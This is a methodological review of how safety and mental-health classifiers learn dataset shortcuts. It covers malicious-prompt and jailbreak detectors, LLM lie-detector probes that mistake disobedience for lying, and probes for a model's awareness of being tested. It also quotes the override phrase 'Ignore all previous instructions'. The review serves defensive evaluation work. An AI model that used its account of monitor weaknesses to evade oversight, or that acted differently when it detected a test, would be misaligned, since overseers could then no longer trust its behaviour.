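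*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) merged five public collections into 262,276 records about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. Most labels were again stand-ins, such as the forum's name. The merged file didn't record which collection or author each post came from, so the researchers couldn't hold out whole collections or authors for testing.

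The dataset also contained 113,081 altered copies of posts, added to enlarge the smaller classes and made by swapping in synonyms and deleting words. After a random split, 50.2% of the test records shared an original post with a training record. A standard search for near-duplicates flagged 29.1% of the test records, but 30.0% of the rest still shared an original post with a training record. Boulila and colleagues therefore matched each copy to its most likely original and kept all versions of a post on the same side of the split. They cite a study by Hammad and Rababah in which a similar correction lowered macro-F1 from about 0.96 to 0.67.

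On the corrected split, a combination of three language models had an F1 of 0.969 for suicidal ideation. That is less impressive than it looks, because 85% of the test posts were suicidal and a program that gave every post that label would score 0.92. On 916 posts from another Reddit dataset, covering only depression and suicidal ideation, the F1 was 0.718. A different mix of posts explains some of the fall. In the original test, the system found about 96% of suicidal posts, judging from its published scores, and called 19% of depression posts suicidal. With the same error rates and equal numbers of each kind of post, it would have scored:

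```
F1 = 2 × 0.96 / (1 + 0.96 + 0.19) = 0.89
```

The remaining drop, from about 0.89 to 0.72, came from more errors on the new posts. Obvious vocabulary is an unlikely cause, because when Boulila and colleagues hid Reddit jargon and the names of conditions in the original test posts, the F1 for suicidal ideation was still 0.965. They acknowledge that the models could be using differences in style between sources, which hiding specific words can't remove.

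### Moving to other platforms and to chats

*Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites work from 2019 and 2020 in which mental health models fitted the peculiarities of one online dataset and did worse on others. More recent tests show that the reason for such a drop is hard to find.

Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four language models to sort posts into "normal", "depression", "anxiety" and "stress". The models had an AUC of 0.983 to 0.987 on posts from the training collection, 0.637 to 0.703 on Reddit comments and 0.596 to 0.611 on tweets. The model with the highest Reddit score had earlier been trained on data that included the Reddit dataset.

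On Reddit comments, all four models were less accurate than a program that always answers "normal". Pall and Yadav report a macro-F1 of 0.224 for that program, which implies that about 81% of the comments were normal, so the program would be right about 81% of the time. The models classified about 75% to 79% of the comments correctly.

But the labels changed along with the platform. The Reddit and Twitter datasets have emotion labels, which Pall and Yadav converted so that an angry tweet counted as "stress" and a fearful one as "anxiety". A model could recognise stress perfectly and still fail this test. The texts were also shorter, averaging 14 words on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, compared with 118 in the training collection. Further training on 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets raised the AUC by 0.216 on average. The models may have learned how people write on each platform, or simply what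 the converted labels meant.

Some classifiers perform almost as well on a second dataset. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) reports an F1 of 97.4% for a language model on Reddit posts and 93.9% on DeepSuiMind, where people express suicidal thoughts only indirectly. This is good evidence of generalisation if the model's training data included nothing from DeepSuiMind.

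Chatbot developers need classifiers that work on conversations, but there is less evidence about those. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found 73 queries about suicidal thoughts in a large set of health benchmarks, of which 62 came from forum posts and only nine from conversation benchmarks. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) uses a psychiatrist's ratings of suicide risk in single Reddit posts, and notes that nobody has tested whether its results carry over to chats.

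*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a crisis filter made by Verily, which employs most of the team. The filter is a language model with detailed instructions. On 1,800 simulated messages the team wrote with language models, it had a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992. Two clinicians labelled the messages and agreed almost perfectly, probably because the messages were clear-cut. Of the 900 crisis messages, 91% stated the danger explicitly, while the other 900 messages dealt with matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results. A filter could classify nearly all of these correctly by separating emotional messages from administrative ones.

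On 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset, which clinicians had also checked, sensitivity hardly changed (0.982) but specificity fell to 0.859. The drop matters because few real messages are about a crisis. If 2% are, the share of the filter's alarms that are correct would fall from 72% to 12%.

The choice of dataset had an even larger effect on OpenAI's moderation model, which caught 42% of the crisis messages in Verily's dataset and 88% in NVIDIA's. The lower figure is probably due to a difference in what counts as a crisis. Verily's dataset includes neglect, psychosis and substance misuse, and the moderation model has no matching category for some of these.

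Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, report on 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A language model flagged 800 conversations that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's separate risk classifier had detected 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 real cases that the classifier had missed. Even if all 456 detections were correct, the classifier missed about 15% of the real cases among the flagged conversations. The chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases.

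In one missed case, a user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency, but the classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in the code. This suggests that the classifier depended on explicit wording, although missed cases don't prove that it used a shortcut. The audit covers real users of only one app, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work on another.

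Wording also varies by age. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* compares methods for detecting such language in what teenagers typed on their phones. A word list made for young people did better than general word lists and a language model given a few examples. Only 0.06% to 0.39% of entries contained suicide-related language, and most of those did not express a current wish to die. By contrast, a classifier trained on r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers learns from a dataset in which half of all texts are labeled "suicidal".

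### Malicious prompts, one dataset at a time

Researchers have tested classifiers of malicious prompts more thoroughly, because many public datasets are available. Some malicious prompts ask directly for harmful content. Others are jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent processes, such as an email.

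In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets with a total of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained probes (small classifiers) on language models' internal activations. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test sets both included prompts from every dataset. Its AUC over all the prompts was 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it. For probes on three other language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points in the same comparison.

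The first figure is very little evidence that the classifier recognises attacks. Fomin had 17 datasets after merging two similar ones, and in 11 of them every prompt has the same label. Applied to Fomin's counts, Polak and colleagues' formula for merged depression corpora gives an AUC of 0.97 for a program that uses only the dataset each prompt came from, compared with 0.697 for those corpora. The datasets are also easy to recognise, since another classifier identified the right one for 96.6% of prompts.

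Even the 0.912 partly measures differences between sources, because the malicious prompts came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. The six datasets that contain both kinds are more informative. The table compares the probe with a program that always predicts the dataset's more common label. Fomin reports results with the same source in the training data for only four of the six, and those tests used somewhat different samples.

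| Dataset | Malicious | Always the more common label | Source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 30% | 70% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| qualifire | 40% | 60% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| deepset | 37% | 63% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| wildjailbreak | 91% | 91% | – | 78.6% |
| BIPIA | 95% | 95% | – | 63.1% |

The probe learned something general, since it did well on safeguard without training on it and beat the simple program on three other datasets. But safeguard may resemble the rest of the collection, and Fomin points out that the test is too easy when datasets were made in similar ways. The low accuracies on the last two datasets may be partly due to the threshold, which Fomin kept at 0.5 throughout.

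Results on datasets with only malicious prompts were just as uneven. The probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which target AI agents that use tools, but only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, so whether a probe works on a particular source can depend on the language model.

Fomin tried seven remedies, including adversarial training, reweighting and balancing the classes. None changed average accuracy on left-out datasets by more than about two points. One remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This improved detection by 21 points on a set of email attacks but worsened it by 34 points on InjecAgent, and average accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect. We would expect these results if the information that identifies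 a dataset overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, which is hard to avoid when most datasets contain only one class.

Fomin also looked for individual features responsible for the gap. Of the 50 features with the most weight in one classifier, 14 lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when one of the datasets was left out of training. But removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features evidently carried the same information, so these 14 don't explain the gap.

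A probe that loses accuracy on new sources can still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the probe with LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, on datasets the probe had not been trained on. At a stricter threshold, the probe wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.0% for LlamaGuard. The probe caught 60% of jailbreaks and LlamaGuard caught 29%, but LlamaGuard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests and the probe only 65%.

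A general-purpose language model that acts as a judge needs no training on these datasets, but its results depend on how the developer words its instructions. With four wordings, Llama-3.1-8B caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and with the most sensitive wording it also wrongly flagged 19% of harmless prompts. Developers can test whether a classifier relies on suspicious words by giving it harmless prompts that contain them. *CourtGuard* (2025) uses a dataset of such prompts, NotInject, to evaluate a prompt injection detector.

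### Lie detectors that respond to obedience

Researchers also train probes to detect when a language model is lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes. They had three language models answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in one of 15 roles with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset has 8,916 answers. A language model checked the labels against known facts, and the first author then reviewed them by hand.

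In this design the instructions reveal the label, because every false answer follows a role-play instruction and every true one follows "You are a helpful assistant." Most of the probes separated true from false answers well. The researchers then placed both true and false answers after the same role-play instruction, so the probes could use only the answers themselves to tell them apart.

They also built three datasets in which a suspected cue favors the false answer. In the first, earlier examples in the conversation make the false answer more likely than the true one. In the second, the character privately believes the false answer. In the third, only the false answer follows a formatting rule. For example, the model must answer in square brackets, but the correct sum appears in round brackets.

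The table gives AUCs for five of the older probes and a new one, all on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC near 0 means the probe consistently rated true answers as more dishonest than false ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
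| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that match or contradict the instructions | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false facts, stated in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The most damaging result came from the last test, where all five older probes treated breaking the formatting rule as a sign of lying, even the one trained only on plain facts. Of the other probes von Klinski and colleagues tested, only one did well on this test, and its scores were inverted on two of the other tests. A monitor that treats disobeying instructions as a sign of lying could flag a model for honestly refusing an instruction and pass one that lied because it was told to.

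The new probe's training data included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, so its perfect scores on the likelihood and obedience tests are unsurprising. Its AUC of 0.98 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction is better evidence, because it was not trained on any of the 15 roles. It also scored at least 0.90 on both other language models. But these tests don't cover every possible cue. On one of the other models, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special datasets but had an AUC of only 0.17 on the same-instruction test, so it had relied on some other cue.

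Researchers also disagree about whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users are exposed to the same falsehood either way. *Position* (2026) takes the opposite view and describes tests of published deception probes on statements labelled honest, including sarcasm, translations of someone else's deceptive line, and answers given as an alien or a medieval peasant. The probes often gave these statements high deception scores, which count as false alarms. If a probe flagged a false medical claim made in a medieval role, it would be right in von Klinski and colleagues' evaluation and wrong in the one *Position* describes.

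A similar problem affects the detection of human lies. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) uses DEFABEL, a collection of texts in which deception depends on what the writer believes, not on whether the claims are true. Detectors that had done well on other datasets did little better than chance on this one. Language models given the same task relied on factual correctness and on whether the writer expressed personal opinions. These are reasonable clues in a dataset where liars state falsehoods, but they don't show whether the writer believes the text.

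### Probes for awareness of being tested

A model that can detect when it is being tested might behave better during the test than in use. Some researchers look for this ability with probes trained to separate benchmark questions from requests by ordinary users. The two differ in format as well as purpose, since many benchmark questions are multiple-choice.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in this way on Llama-3.1-8B, using samples matched for length. Devbunova then had another language model rewrite users' requests in benchmark format, and trained a second probe on test prompts and users' requests, each in both formats. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

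| Prompts | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational "test" prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe evidently relied on format rather than formality, since rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. However, a request rewritten as a question with four options arguably does look like a test, so classifying it as one may not have been a mistake.

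*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the second probe as recovering a genuine signal of context. The evidence for that is weak, because the labels still coincide with the source. All the users' requests, in both formats, came from ShareGPT, a collection of chats. All the "test" prompts came from elsewhere, with the conversational ones taken from the opening lines of MuTual, a dataset of dialogues. The probe could therefore have scored this well by learning to recognise ShareGPT.

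Another of Devbunova's results supports that suspicion. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the probes are not general safety monitors. The prompts were also written to test models, so a probe that recognised tests should have flagged at least some of them.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter design. Its probe was trained on 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task once as a test and once as a request for help, with style, length and topic matched. The researchers then tested the probe on four datasets they had not used to make the pairs. The matching keeps format differences out of the training data, but one of the four datasets contains real chats and the others are benchmarks, so format could still affect the test results.

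Researchers who use matched pairs must also choose how to word the contrast. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that wrapped identical tasks in several descriptions of a test and of ordinary use. Published studies had disagreed about whether the signal grows or shrinks as models get larger, and the researchers could reproduce either result by changing only the wording. The ranking of the models also changed with the wording, so adding more test questions would not settle the disagreement, although averaging over many wordings could.

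## Applying the depression field's tests to safety classifiers

The tests from the depression studies need little more than labels and a record of where each item came from, so developers can also apply them to safety classifiers, which take text or a model's internal activations as input instead of a voice. Developers first have to decide what in their own data corresponds to the speaker, the microphone, the interviewer and the corpus.

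| Depression data | Safety data | Where the match is close | Where it is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | User, conversation or seed prompt | Items from one group resemble each other, and a random split puts them on both sides | One user can send both dangerous and harmless messages, while each DAIC-WOZ speaker has one label |
| Microphone and room | Template, formatting and the model that generated the text | They affect every item and may go with one label | Attackers choose templates for a purpose, so a template can be real evidence |
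| Interviewer's question | System prompt or scenario | Someone other than the user wrote it, and it can reveal the label | It usually comes before the user's message, while Ellie's follow-ups react to the answers |
| Corpus | Source dataset | Differences in prevalence create the same cue | Many safety sources contain only one class |

Seed prompts are harmful requests that developers rewrite to build a larger dataset. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defence against jailbreaks, applies 22 attack methods to each of 1,120 seed prompts, giving 25,760 test prompts including the originals. If someone trained a classifier on a random 80% of these, the training data would contain another version of the same request for practically every prompt in the other 20%. The classifier could then recognise the request, much as a depression detector recognises a speaker's voice.

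A system prompt contains the developer's instructions to the model and comes before the user's message. Two of the 18 datasets in Fomin's collection consist of attempts to extract a password. They share one system prompt, which gives the password and forbids the model to reveal it. All 10,114 items in these two datasets are malicious. A program that checked only for that system prompt would catch about a fifth of the malicious prompts in the collection, presumably with no false alarms.

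If the classifier's input includes the assistant's replies, they are a closer match for Ellie's follow-up questions, because they react to what the user wrote. A reply such as "I can't help with that" shows that the model has already treated the request as harmful. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, describes a similar fault in a hospital model for predicting sepsis. One of its inputs was whether doctors had prescribed antibiotics, which they usually do after diagnosing sepsis.

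### Before training the classifier

The first step is to record the groups while collecting the data, because they are difficult to reconstruct later. For each item, developers should store the source dataset, user or conversation, seed prompt, template, generating model, rater and date. *SoK* (2025) describes JailbreakDB, which combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources with 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14. Entries in its source column may name a dataset, a collection of datasets or an attack method. None of its five columns identifies the seed prompt, so anyone who wants to keep versions of a request together has to match them by text.

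The second step is to run nuisance-only baselines. Text has no equivalent of the silence in a recording, so developers must choose which parts of the input to keep. They could train one classifier on the system prompt alone, another on the template with the request deleted, and a third on length, punctuation and line breaks. A high score shows that a cue is available, but not that the full classifier uses it. To test that, developers can put the same request into a different template and check whether the classifier's answer changes. This is easier than changing the background noise in a recording, although developers must make sure the new template doesn't change how harmful the request is.

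The third step is to calculate the group-only AUC with Polak and colleagues' formula for merged depression corpora. The formula requires only the number of positive and negative items in each group.

### An invented example

Suppose a team is building a classifier for messages that suggest a risk of suicide. The sources and numbers here are invented.

| Source | Items | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
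| Crisis forum | 500 | 450 (90%) | 50 |
| General advice forum | 300 | 150 (50%) | 150 |
| Chatbot logs | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 950 |

A program that knows only the source gives the crisis forum the highest score and the chatbot logs the lowest.

```
all pairs:                           650 × 1,150         = 747,500
crisis positive, advice negative:    450 × 150           =  67,500   right
crisis positive, chatbot negative:   450 × 950           = 427,500   right
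advice positive, chatbot negative:   150 × 950           = 142,500   right
same source:        450 × 50 + 150 × 150 + 50 × 950      =  92,500   tie

AUC = (637,500 + 92,500 / 2) / 747,500 = 0.91
```

The team can therefore get an AUC of 0.91 from the source alone, without processing the text of the messages. Only 12% of the pairs compare two items from the same source, so the pooled AUC depends little on how well a classifier finds the dangerous messages within a source. A classifier that always ranked the sources in the order above, and separated positive from negative items within each source with an AUC of 0.70, would have a pooled AUC of 0.94. If it guessed within each source, it would still get 0.91. The team should report the AUC for each source separately.

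Discarding items until every source is half positive would reduce the source-only AUC to 0.5, but it would leave only 500 of the 1,800 items. To balance the sources by adding items instead, the team would need 400 more negative posts from the crisis forum and 900 more positive messages from the chatbot. At the current rates, the team would have to label about 4,000 more posts and 18,000 more messages to find them.

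### Tests that require training

The fourth step is to compare splits with and without group overlap, as Yeh and colleagues did with speakers. The test items and the size of the training set stay the same, so any gain from the overlap comes from recognising the users or seed prompts. The gain is likely to be smaller for users than for speakers in DAIC-WOZ, because recognising a user who sends both kinds of message isn't enough to determine the label.

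The fifth step is to shuffle the labels within each source and train again. If all versions of a seed prompt share a label, they should also share the new one. In the invented example, a classifier that recognises the three sources would still have an AUC of about 0.91 after the shuffle, even though the labels would no longer be related to suicide risk.

This test fails when all of a source's prompts belong to one class, because shuffling identical labels changes nothing. Eleven of Fomin's 17 sources (counting the two password datasets as one) have only one class, and they supply 61% of the prompts. A classifier trained after the shuffle could still learn to detect real attacks from those sources, so a high score wouldn't show that it had relied on recognizing the source.

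The sixth step is to hold out each whole source in turn and train on the rest. Each run took minutes with Fomin's simple probes, but fine-tuning a large model once per source could take a lot of compute. Similar sources should be held out together as well as separately. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content. Fomin's probe classified 71.1% of them correctly when only one of the two datasets was missing from the training data, and 44.6% when both were.

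Developers also need a data source they don't use until the final test. For three of the four language models in the main comparison, Fomin chose the network layer by its average accuracy on the left-out datasets, so those results are probably a little too high. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a developer makes 50 choices by looking at the test set. Accuracy is then 92% on that set, but 86% on data the developer has never used.

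The last step is to report uncertainty over groups instead of items. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the probe's AUC on left-out datasets. This interval is narrow because it treats some 105,000 prompts as independent. Accuracy on the individual sources ranged from 43% to nearly 100%, with an average of 80.6%. Treating the prompts as the units gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. If the 17 sources were a random sample of all the places that prompts might come from, the margin would be about 8 points:

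```
standard deviation between sources = 16.4 points
margin = 2.12 × 16.4 / √17 = 8.4 points
```

A developer who wants to know how the classifier will do on a new source needs the second figure.

### Few sources

With three sources, the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 times the standard deviation of accuracy across sources. If a classifier were 90%, 75% and 60% accurate on the three left-out sources, the average would be 75% with a margin of 37 percentage points, so the interval would extend beyond 100%. Resampling the sources doesn't help, because a random draw of three with repeats allowed leaves out at least one source 78% of the time.

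Baygin and colleagues point out that ten thousand images from three hospitals provide only three tests of transfer to a new hospital. They recommend reporting the result for each hospital, and a safety team with three datasets can do no better than report the result for each dataset. More items from the same three datasets would make each result more precise but wouldn't show how the classifier performs on a fourth.

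### Unknown and overlapping groups

Developers may not know which texts belong to which group. A company might remove user identifiers from chat logs to protect privacy, and a public dataset may not include information about who wrote its prompts. Grouping similar texts automatically helps, but Boulila and colleagues' search for near-duplicates in mental health posts missed many altered copies.

Copies can also appear in different sources. *REFORMS* warns about "Frankenstein" datasets, which merge several collections and may include the same data twice. In an audit of the malicious-prompt collection, Fomin put exact duplicates across datasets at 10.5%, all of them harmless prompts such as common instructions and email headers. When two datasets share a prompt and only one is left out of training, the other copy stays in the training data, so leaving out whole datasets does not eliminate this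 leak, contrary to what Fomin writes. The classifier's false-alarm rate on new sources may therefore look slightly lower than it is.

An item can also belong to several groups at once. Each prompt in *AlcaTRAz* has both a seed and a form, meaning one of the 22 attacks or no attack. To test a classifier on new requests in new forms, a developer could hold out 224 seeds and 5 of the 23 forms:

```
test set:       224 new seeds × 5 new forms             =  1,120
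training set:   896 other seeds × 18 other forms        = 16,128
unused:         224 × 18  +  896 × 5                    =  8,512
```

In the unused third of the data, only the seed or only the form is new. Grouping by generating model or rater as well would leave even less data for training.

If a classifier is built on a large language model, the test prompts may also have been in that model's original training data. Baygin and colleagues note that no later split can undo this. Prompts written after the model's training data was collected are safer to test with.

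### When one source supplies all the positives

*AlcaTRAz* takes all 1,120 of its harmless test prompts from the question-and-answer website Quora, and none of its malicious ones. A program that recognised Quora questions would therefore get every item right. Datasets that take all their suicidal posts from r/SuicideWatch have the same fault. As with the hospital laptop and the university studio, no split or adversarial training can separate the source from the target.

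Developers need new data that break the link between a text's label and its source or format. They could collect harmless posts from r/SuicideWatch and suicidal ones from other forums, or write harmless requests in the templates that attackers use. Safety researchers have an advantage here over depression researchers, who can't make a healthy person depressed to record the same voice in both states. But if a language model writes only the new harmless examples, the classifier can use the model's style as another shortcut, so the same model should write examples of both classes.

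A small set of such examples may be enough for testing, because a classifier that relied on the source would make visible mistakes, such as flagging a harmless post from the crisis forum.

### Wording that is both signal and artefact

Laptop hiss is never a symptom of depression, so a detector can ignore it without losing evidence of the illness. In text, the quirks of a dataset are rarely so easy to separate from signs of a real attack. "Ignore all previous instructions" may be common in one dataset because of a template, but real attackers write it too. Long role-play scenarios are typical of some jailbreak datasets and are also a common way to attack a model. When Fomin removed the information that best identified each dataset, detection became much worse for some attacks and better for others.

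A nuisance-only baseline is therefore harder to interpret for text than for silence. A developer has to judge whether the cue would still predict the label in deployment. Role-play might still predict it, at least for a while, but the number of blank lines after each prompt in a dataset would not.

### Attackers and new versions

Attackers can send a deployed safety classifier hundreds of variations to find one that it misses. Depressed people may hide their symptoms, but they don't usually probe a detector this way. Attackers will also use any cue that the classifier depends on. If it relies on a particular template, they only have to stop using that template. Fomin stresses that testing on left-out datasets measures how a classifier handles ordinary differences between sources, not how well it resists attack, and cites work in which attackers who adapted to their targets got past twelve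 recent defences. A classifier that does well on every left-out source still needs testing by people who are trying to fool it.

Ordinary users change as well. *REFORMS* lists changes in technology, population and behaviour among the reasons a model's performance declines over time. Developers can measure some of this decline by training on older messages and testing on newer ones, so the record should include the date.

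A probe also depends on the language model whose activations it uses. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught nearly all the InjecAgent attacks, but on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, a final-layer probe caught 64.8% and an earlier-layer probe caught 28.7%. A new model therefore needs a new probe and new tests. The closest equivalent in the depression studies is a change of recording equipment.

### Which practices transfer best

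| Rank | Practice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recording groups | It costs little at collection, works for any kind of data, and all the other group tests depend on it |
| 2 | Group-only AUC | The arithmetic is identical and needs no training |
| 3 | Uncertainty over groups | The statistics are the same, though few sources give a wide interval |
| 4 | Holding out whole sources | It closely matches use on new material, but sources may define the label differently |
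| 5 | Size-matched splits with and without overlap | They work well for seed prompts, but less well for users who send both kinds of message |
| 6 | Nuisance-only baselines | They are easy to run, but wording can be legitimate evidence |
| 7 | Shuffling labels within sources | It does nothing in sources with one class, which are common in safety data |

The ranking reflects how well each practice transfers from depression data to safety data, not how informative it is. Holding out sources is the most informative of the seven for a classifier that will be used on new material. A team with little time could start with the group-only AUC, since a value near 1 would mean the team needs different data before training anything.

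Adversarial training and other remedies would rank below all seven tests. They gave small or doubtful gains in the depression studies, and none of the seven remedies Fomin tried came close to removing the gap between familiar and new sources.

Medical guidance supports the top of this ranking. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presents TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item checklist for prediction models that use data from several hospitals, studies or countries. Under the checklist, researchers report the sample size and number of cases in each source, along with performance in each source and its uncertainty intervals. The sample sizes and case counts are enough to calculate a source-only AUC, although the checklist doesn't include that calculation. Debray and colleagues recommend that researchers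 say so if nobody recorded the sources. The checklist doesn't cover repeated measurements from the same person, so it applies to source datasets but not to users or seed prompts.

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, the explanatory paper published with the checklist of the same name, describes a model that predicted poor outcomes after brain injury. The model had an AUC of 0.740 in the trial used to build it and 0.779 in a different trial. Much of the increase came from the second trial's more varied patients, who were easier to tell apart. By the same logic, a source full of borderline messages will lower a good classifier's AUC, so a drop on a left-out source isn't proof of a shortcut.

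In *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), IMDRF, an international forum of medical device regulators, asks developers to address every potential source of dependence between training and test data, including patients, sites and how the data were acquired. This supports recording groups and splitting the data by them, though the document gives general principles without specifying methods. IMDRF also calls for monitoring after deployment, which matters even more when people try to evade the classifier.

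The main disagreement with this guidance is over shuffling. Baygin and colleagues' sample methods paragraph includes 999 shuffles of the labels between people. That is sensible for a medical study with patients and healthy people at the same site, but it would be much less useful for a collection like Fomin's. Shuffling across all the sources would also erase the differences in prevalence between sources, and shuffling within each source would leave most labels unchanged.

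Guidance on evaluating AI models is less developed. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends varied test items, so that a shared quirk is less likely to affect the results. This is good advice if the items come from different sources, since a thousand varied questions from one website can still share its formatting. The document mainly covers measuring what models can do, and it excludes testing safeguards and building new evaluations.

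A NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) is more directly useful for the third practice. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which can divide the variation in benchmark results into parts, such as the part due to differences in question difficulty. A safety team with more than a handful of source datasets could include the source as one of those parts and estimate how much its classifier's accuracy varies between sources.
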